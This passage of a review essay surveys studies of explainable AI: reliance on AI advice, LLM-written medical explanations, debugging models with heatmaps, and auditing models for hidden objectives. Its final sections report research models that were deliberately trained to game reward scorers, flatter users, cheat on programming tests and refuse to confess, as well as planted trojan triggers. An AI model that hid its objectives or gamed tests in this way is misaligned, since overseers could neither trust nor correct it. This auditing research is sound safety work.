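Forcing people to think also made the system seem more complicated to them. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so an employer that chose a system by asking its staff might well pick the one that let the most errors through. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy hard thinking, but the fall from 50% to 37% among the rest was not statistically significant.

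The experiment also supports the view that people often ignore information that would let them check an answer. The AI made its mistakes by failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. A participant could therefore have noticed, for example, that rice was in the photograph but not on the list. Most participants who were shown the advice straight away still followed it when it was wrong. Those who were forced to think still followed nearly half of the wrong advice.

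### Combining judgments without advice

In all these experiments, people had to decide whether to accept the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that avoids this. A person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, that is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie. When all the judgments are independent and both people are equally accurate,

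accuracy = h × p + h × (1 − p) × h + (1 − h) × p × h

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person also has to be right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the combined accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, or 82.6%, which is higher than either achieves alone. In practice the gain will be smaller, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases difficult.

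Berger and colleagues used existing data from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos to calculate what their procedure would have decided for every possible pair of people. The procedure did better than unexplained advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

Four of these datasets also included a total of 16 conditions with explanations. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and less accurate in three. For dermatologists, explained advice was no better than unexplained advice, while the independent procedure gained 3 points.

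The advantage came from cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. In the ten datasets with unexplained advice, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in about 13. People who received advice switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the 21 cases but kept their own in 80% of the 13, so they decided correctly in about 17 or 18 cases in total. Independent tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the 21 cases and against it in 47% of the 13, so they decided correctly in about 21 in total.

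So the main problem here was underreliance, whereas Buçinca and colleagues mostly saw overreliance. One likely reason is that in some of these datasets, including the one on fake videos, people made a decision before they saw the advice. People who have already decided may be reluctant to change their minds, which is a further risk of making them think first.

Berger and colleagues also looked separately at how well people tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to accept advice at all. With z as the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are

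d′ = z(a) − z(b)

c = −½ × [z(a) + z(b)]

Here a and b refer only to cases in which the person and the AI disagree. A higher d′ means people are better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and a lower c means they are more willing to accept advice. If we apply the formulas to all cases in the worked example, the explanation raises d′ only from 0.36 to 0.41 but lowers c from −1.46 to −1.85, so it mainly makes people more compliant. In the real data, explanations had no clear overall effect on either measure.

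The result of 11 out of 16 needs some caution. Eight of the 16 conditions come from Bansal and colleagues' work on beer and book reviews, and seven come from a single study of fake hotel reviews. Four of those seven are not fair tests of well-explained advice, because three showed people highlighted words or examples but no recommendation, and one used a random heatmap.

The formula did worse than people with advice in three cases, all from the hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51% of the time on these, so a tie-breaker is practically guessing and can't add much. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, the formula gives about 69.5%, while people with advice reached 74.6%. Letting the AI decide would be more accurate in such a case.

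The procedure also takes more staff time, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of its advantage may come from that extra opinion, but Berger and colleagues did not compare it with two people who both received advice. They suggest using junior staff for the first judgment and calling in an expert only for disagreements. A bank could do this with two loan officers and no explanation method, but it would still have to find reasons to give the applicants it refused.

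## Explanations written by language models, in medicine and elsewhere

Explanations written by a language model, like the letter to the refused German applicant, can be easier to read and more convincing than SHAP scores. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues in which members of the public found a written explanation more convincing than the SHAP scores alone in 93% of cases. The written explanations also improved their understanding of the model's reasoning, but didn't affect how often they agreed with its decisions.

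However, a language model can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Unlike a path drawn through a maze, a paragraph of reasons doesn't make a mistake visible, so readers need to know enough about the subject to find it. Two medical studies published in 2026 tested how people handle this problem, and their results seem to conflict on whether written explanations help doctors.

### Lay people judging moles

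*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. An image classifier was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

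Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a GradCAM heatmap, similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's prediction, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis and say nothing else. The text therefore didn't describe how the classifier had reached its prediction, and the instructions did not allow GPT-4V to disagree.

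The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with their decisions without AI.

| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, the largest gain and the largest loss of any group. The extra loss on wrong predictions was significant (p = .035). With these figures, written explanations increase overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This classifier was right 83% of the time, so the group with written explanations improved most overall, although the groups did not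 differ significantly in their final accuracy.

That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't. Someone who mistakes a mole for melanoma makes an unnecessary visit to the doctor, while someone who makes the opposite mistake may leave a cancer untreated. With AI, people improved mostly by mistaking fewer ordinary moles for melanoma.

Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was rated poorly, written explanations still improved people's accuracy more than heatmaps or similar photographs did.

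The misleading texts rarely contained invented symptoms. In one case, the classifier labeled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay person can see some irregularity in the photograph but can't judge how much it matters, so checking the explanation may only make her more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

### Family doctors and harder diagnoses

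In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from a far larger range of skin diseases. The researchers selected photographs so that the AI would be correct about 79% of the time. The physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases on their own and in 33% with the AI's help.

Physicians who saw only the prediction and its confidence improved by 25.8 points, and those who also saw a written explanation improved by 17.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better (p = .268), so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the explanation helped or hurt.

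When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that medical knowledge protected them from bad advice. But accuracy is a weak test of that. On their own, physicians were correct about 11% of the time, compared with about 70% for lay people, so they had few correct answers that bad advice could change. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same.

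The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but they put the right diagnosis first in only 33% and listed it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. They presumably often listed the AI's suggestion below their own. This caution would protect somewhat against the AI's mistakes, but it also led them to miss many correct answers.

Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. They found more "deferential" people, defined as those who gave right answers only when the AI was right, among the students than among the physicians (p = .037). But a student who ignored the AI would also fit that definition if they didn't know the answers to the cases it got wrong. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what the students knew rather than how readily they deferred.

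Written explanations may also have helped the physicians tell when they were likely to be wrong, which would let them refer those patients to a specialist. The physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (.494) than when they worked without AI (.084).

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

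One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, which produced both the diagnosis and the explanation. The first of these got a short answer with little or no explanation, the second got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, and the third got step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

| Advice | Average length | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
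|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations. GPT-4 never gave correct step-by-step reasoning for a wrong diagnosis.)

Only the step-by-step reasoning significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI. Radiologists who received it scored 7.2 points higher than those who received short answers (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = .040). After adjusting for experience and other characteristics, the researchers report a difference of 7.0 points, which was not significant (p = .081). They report the same figures for a second comparison, so one of the two may be a mistake.

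Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. That fits the comparison with the ranked list, where radiologists followed the first diagnosis most of the time when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five possibilities makes people less likely to think of a sixth. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with short answers.

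Some of the advantage over short answers probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which is one more correct answer in 20 cases. If the two sets of answers differed in only that case, better advice could have raised the radiologists' accuracy by at most five points, and less if many of them would have solved the case anyway.

The researchers checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still did better than short answers (p = .016). But they found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong. There, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with short answers and 95.8% with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this second check excludes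 the cases in which the AI's support mattered most. That is reasonable, since scores this high leave little room for improvement, but it also means that the main result depends on cases in which some groups received better advice than others.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. The explanations brought the radiologists closer to its accuracy but did not produce complementary performance.

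### Why the two medical studies differ

The two studies may not conflict. For the family doctors, adding a written explanation could have had any effect from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. For the radiologists, replacing a short answer with step-by-step reasoning could have produced a gain of anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points. A gain of two points would be consistent with both.

If the difference is real, it could have come from what the researchers compared. Xu and colleagues compared a written explanation with a bare prediction and a percentage, which tested whether doctors benefit from being given reasons. Spitzer and colleagues' short answers often included some reasons already. For a woman with a mass in one eye and others in her liver, for example, the short answer also explained why this suggested a cancer that had spread from the eye. Their study therefore tested whether doctors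 benefit from more detailed reasons.

In the dermatology study, GPT-4V had to justify another model's diagnosis, whereas in the radiology study GPT-4 made its own. Asking for an explanation could therefore change the advice only in the radiology study.

The radiologists probably found the explanations easier to check because they had a description of the patient as well as images, and the step-by-step reasoning connected the diagnosis to details in that description. A radiologist could confirm that the woman had been blind in that eye for years, then decide whether this fitted the proposed cancer. The family doctors had only a photograph. In a real consultation they would also have asked about the patient's history and examined the skin, so they might find a written explanation more useful there.

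Expertise is another possible reason. The radiologists were working in their own field, while the family doctors were diagnosing skin diseases outside a specialist clinic. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the dermatology study, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Specialists have also benefited from explanations when diagnosing skin disease. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = .013), although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

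But the benefit doesn't simply grow with expertise. Lay people improved more with written explanations than with any other kind, mainly because they followed an AI that was usually right. Spitzer and colleagues saw much the same pattern among the radiologists regardless of experience or specialisation, though the groups compared were small.

Whether people make their own decision before seeing the advice probably matters less. Xu and colleagues asked half of their participants to decide before seeing the AI's prediction and showed it to the other half at the start. Final accuracy was almost the same either way, for both lay people and physicians. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but this is a difference of about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions. The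 radiologists made no unaided diagnosis first, and they still did best with the most detailed reasoning.

Both studies used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. For lay people, fewer mistakes would increase the average benefit of a persuasive explanation. The remaining mistakes could still do as much harm, and people might be less prepared for them.

### Persuasive wording

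A company could ask a language model to write more persuasive explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested the effect of such explanations on 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o also made a prediction for each case and was right roughly 70% of the time.

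One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or an extremely persuasive one that used exaggerated language. The researchers expected people to follow the AI more often and decide less accurately as the explanations became more persuasive.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03), but the extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase how often they followed it. Perhaps the exaggeration made some people suspicious. Participants also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text, even though timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

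An ordinary explanation can therefore be enough to increase compliance, even if a company doesn't ask for persuasive text. In this experiment, much of the additional compliance was with wrong predictions. Persuasive wording may also have made it harder for people to do better than the AI. About 30% did so with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, and about 23% with either kind of persuasive explanation, but this difference was not significant.

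The experiment covered only one attempt at persuasion per case. A chatbot that can answer objections might have a stronger effect.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The same kind of explanation can work quite differently on different tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer.

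The first used visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only when they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81.

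In the second experiment, 100 students worked on similar puzzles in five groups. One group had no AI. The others saw an AI's answer alone or together with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer. In the third experiment, 80 students worked on logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's answer was shown alone or with probabilities, an expert's explanation, or an explanation by ChatGPT-5. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

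| Task | Added to the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

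On the visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected 13 of the 80 wrong answers they saw, while people with probabilities corrected 30 of 80. The researchers found no significant difference in error correction across the four groups with AI (p = .055), but with 20 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real effect. The two groups also saw answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the answers and wrote the explanations for one group, while the other group saw answers and probabilities from a network trained on this type of puzzle. Some of the network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

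Even if the difference is real, it had little effect on overall accuracy, because people with written explanations followed more of the AI's right answers. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them, while people who worked alone scored 24.6%.

On the logic questions, students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations followed the AI's right answers and corrected its wrong ones more often than any other group. They were significantly more accurate than every other group, and their accuracy exceeded the AI's 60%. This could be complementary performance, but nobody answered these questions without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the students would have done as well alone.

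The researchers suggest that written explanations suit a verbal task. Readers can compare each step of an argument about a logic question with the question's text, but they have to turn a description of a pattern of shapes back into a picture before they can check it. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to check an answer.

The two tasks differed in other ways, though. ChatGPT-5 is a newer model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may have written better explanations. Probabilities were also less informative on the logic questions, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned its wrong answers a probability near 100%.

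The expert's explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, where they had not significantly improved accuracy. They were also verbal, yet people who read them scored 17 points lower than those who read ChatGPT-5's. So the use of verbal explanations for a verbal task can't fully explain the improvement. Even the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations, who were paid to be right, failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers they saw.

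## Whether explanations help developers find and fix faults

Developers can rerun a model on altered inputs, compare thousands of cases, and change the model if something is wrong with it. A loan officer, by contrast, has to accept or reject one recommendation at a time, often with no way of checking it. An explanation is supposed to expose a wrong basis for the model's output, so that the developer can recognise it as wrong and remove it by changing the data or the model.

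Ordinary testing tends to miss these faults, which *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls "right for the wrong reasons" bugs. Developers usually test a model on cases held back from the data they collected to train it. If every bird in the training photographs is in front of a blue sky, so is every bird in the test photographs, and a model that has learned only to recognise sky will score highly.

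### An asthma rule and a source tag

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known success, which dates from the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network predicted best. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

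The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. No accuracy score could have shown this, because the rule predicted past deaths correctly, so people had to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to recognize the problem.

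The researchers decided against using the neural network, although nobody had seen the asthma rule in it, because it had learned from the same data and could contain the same pattern and others that nobody had thought of. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and found the asthma effect again. A doctor could correct it by editing that feature's curve. In this case people could both find the fault and fix it, but they were using models that are interpretable by design, so it is not evidence for explanations added afterwards.

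*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.) On many photographs, the classifier's heatmap highlighted a line of text in the corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had such a tag. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse.

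The heatmap suggested where to look, and the cutting and pasting confirmed that the tag changed the output. Recognising the fault took almost no expertise, because anyone can tell that a caption isn't part of a horse. Recognising a fault in a medical model can take a lot of expertise, and a developer who lacks it might mistake the model's sensible use of a patient's age for a fault and remove it.

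### Faults that researchers planted

These cases can't show how often explanations fail, because nobody reports a fault they overlooked. Researchers have therefore built faults into models and checked whether explanations reveal them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs after placing all the birds in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier then sorted pictures of only sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the heatmap methods they tried highlighted the background. The same methods were much less useful for another common fault, wrong labels in the training data. A model that had learned from the correct label of a picture and one that had learned from a wrong label produced heatmaps for that picture that looked alike.

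They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the heatmap method, and 2 or 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

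The heatmaps probably raised some doubts about the model that relied on backgrounds. But everyone saw heatmaps, so there was no comparison group without them. People also know what dogs look like, but they might depend more on explanations in an unfamiliar subject.

The participants might have done better if someone had told them to watch for backgrounds. A follow-up by the same lead researchers, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), concerns faults that the developer does not already suspect. One of its models estimated age from X-rays of hands, and the researchers had added a hospital's tag to every training X-ray of a child before puberty. Heatmaps highlighted the tag when an X-ray had one, but a developer who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only X-rays without it. Heatmaps for untagged X-rays differed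 somewhat between sound and faulty models, but a developer normally has no sound copy for comparison. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag for sound models that ignored it, which could lead someone to repair a fault that doesn't exist. When the planted signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, heatmaps did not reliably reveal it even to someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues then had 200 people rate dog classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible misleading signals. The experiment covered heatmaps, concept scores (which measure how strongly an output depends on a user-defined concept), and lists of the training images that most influenced an output. The table shows median ratings.

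| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for a fault nobody suspects. That seems slightly too strong, since people without a warning rated the faulty model one point lower when they had any kind of explanation. But a rating of 3 indicates hesitation, and a company could still sell the model. The warning also made people with concept scores more suspicious of the sound model, so general caution may partly explain why they rejected the faulty one.

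*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults, disputing the conclusion that they are ineffective. It proposes a measure of this ability that works for every type of explanation. An explanation that contains traces of a fault still helps only if a developer notices them.

Developers can avoid depending on the images they happen to have by using methods that generate new ones to provoke a particular output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested such methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label, in a general image classifier. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the classifier label the picture "bullfrog" about 96% of the time, and a fork made it choose "cicada" 31% of the time.

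The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, which is an unrealistic advantage. Most still had trouble locating it better than a simple edge detector. For the nine image-generating methods, groups of 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did considerably better than that with the best methods, but no method helped them identify the trigger more than half the time. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of wood grain.

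A developer looking for a real fault has no list of eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that models learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. But they caution that a method could fail on these 12 trojans and still be useful for other purposes.

### What developers do with explanations

Developers need to understand both the model and the tools that explain it. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists as they used SHAP and a readable model to examine data with planted problems, then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many trusted the tools too much, and some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was fine. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. Developers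 reassured in this way can be less likely to find a fault than if they had no tool.

Developers are nevertheless the main users of explanations. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Roughly 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and most of these struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. They hoped explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken". In organisations that already used explanations of individual outputs, the readers were mostly machine learning engineers checking models before release, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The people affected by a decision seldom saw an explanation.

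One reason was that explanations often conflicted with what experts believed. Organisations generally treated the experts' judgement as correct, and engineers investigated the differences before anyone else saw the explanation. This is a sensible way to find faults, because it brings in knowledge that the explanation lacks. It would have caught the asthma rule. But if engineers kept adjusting an explanation until it matched the experts' expectations, they would hide both the model's faults and anything it had learned that the experts didn't know.

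Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people about their practice. The interviews show who used explanations and why, but not how well the explanations worked, because the researchers did not count the faults that people found. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on AI, and were probably more interested in the subject than the average company.

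### Removing a fault

Finding a fault gives a developer what Langer and colleagues call epistemic satisfaction, but substantial satisfaction requires fixing it. For a model that has learned to associate aeroplanes with blue sky, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) suggests collecting more varied data or changing the training procedure. Developers can also penalise the model during training whenever the heatmap highlights something the model should ignore. This requires a faithful heatmap, because otherwise the model might learn to produce heatmaps that don't highlight the sky while still using it.

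The safest check is to test the repaired model directly. The 2022 study of hospital tags contains a suitable test, which the researchers used to confirm that their faulty models were faulty. They took images that had no tag and that the model did not assign to the tagged class, then added the tag:

spurious score = images that switch to the tagged class ÷ all images tested

They called a model faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1. A successful repair should bring the score below 0.1. The test can be run without an explanation of the model, but it only works for a signal that someone has already thought of.

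Participants in the planted-fault experiments described above rated models or identified triggers, but none were asked to repair anything. The evidence that explanations help developers fix faults therefore consists mostly of individual cases. In the asthma case, the repair was easy because the model had a separate part for each feature.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Large language models can have faults that no single input reveals, such as an objective that the model pursues but does not disclose. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that score its answers during training, even where users would not want the result. For instance, the model added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it believed these programs would score them higher. Four teams then investigated the model without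 knowing its objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found the fault in a model. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that access matters but does not show which kind, because the successful teams used several techniques and their searches of the training data may have been enough on their own.

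One technique was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features. A person or another model then names each feature based on the passages of text in which it is active.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a more ordinary task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe trained directly on the model's activations detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of requests that were not in its training data. Probes that used the features of sparse autoencoders did worse, especially on unfamiliar requests. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison applies to faults that developers can already describe, because a probe has to learn from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders could still have an advantage in finding objectives that developers don't know about, since nobody has labelled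 examples of those.

### Looking inside compared with asking questions

Several projects in 2026 tested this with many models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flattered the user, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

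The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could use only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another language model to write many pieces of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, and it required no access to the target model's internals. Tools that used internals helped on some models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the type of model that was easiest to investigate. They made the agent perform slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confession. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

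They did help in one case, where a model was biased against the regulation of AI. The agent noticed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features related to regulation and criticism of government. But with several other tools, including two that worked only with text, it noticed the bias in 14 or 15 attempts.

The agent also missed faults when it had the evidence. Some models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Like the doctors and engineers, it needed an idea of what might be wrong before the explanation was useful. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may use such tools better.

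*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) examined when looking inside a model adds useful information. The researchers trained 720 small language models to use a secret rule to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as the price and colour of a car. Some models learned to state their true rule when asked, others learned to state a false one, and others were not trained to explain themselves. Another language model was given ten decisions, in most cases with the output of one tool, and tried to work out the rule. The table shows how accurately the rule it inferred predicted further decisions.

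| Information besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

If a model explains itself honestly, asking it is as good as any internal analysis. The best attribution method, a variant of the gradient, helped when the model's explanation was missing or false, but only by about four or five points. The other internal methods gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues investigated why and found that the gradient scores mostly reflected whether a piece of information affected the decision. Scores from sparse autoencoders were no better than chance at showing this, so they could reveal that the model had registered a car's colour, but not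 that the colour led to its answer of yes.

These models were small and their rules simple, so the results don't transfer directly to a large commercial system. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail on such easy cases are unlikely to succeed on harder ones. That is plausible, though methods designed to explain complicated behaviour may be of little help when a model follows only a few simple rules.

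Whether internal tools help also depends on the kind of fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent searched for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. All three internal tools helped it find biases about race, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding biases about age. The agent's success without internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned its bias in its text. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that ordinary questioning works well when models reveal their reasons.

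Planted faults may also be unusually easy to detect in a model's internals, because the training that creates them can leave distinctive traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function that returns a random number, and it misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but "max" was misleading because the highest possible number depended on both. When an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

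The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test three tools for examining a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders. A language model read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when the predictor was a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which makes it less likely that a more capable predictor alone would have made the tools useful.

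The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other. Outputs from one tool, which describes activations in sentences, explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. In other cases, the outputs helped with one prediction and misled the predictor on the next.

Karvonen and colleagues did not allow the tools to change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. The test therefore excluded some of the more promising uses of internal analysis, such as steering. But a developer who wants to know whether parameter names cause an error can simply rename them. A full investigation of this kind cost about one or two dollars. It also produces an explanation that developers can check, and it suggests what a repair would have to change. It does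 not repair the model, which will still encounter parameters called "max" and "min" in other programs.

### Research that aims at knowledge

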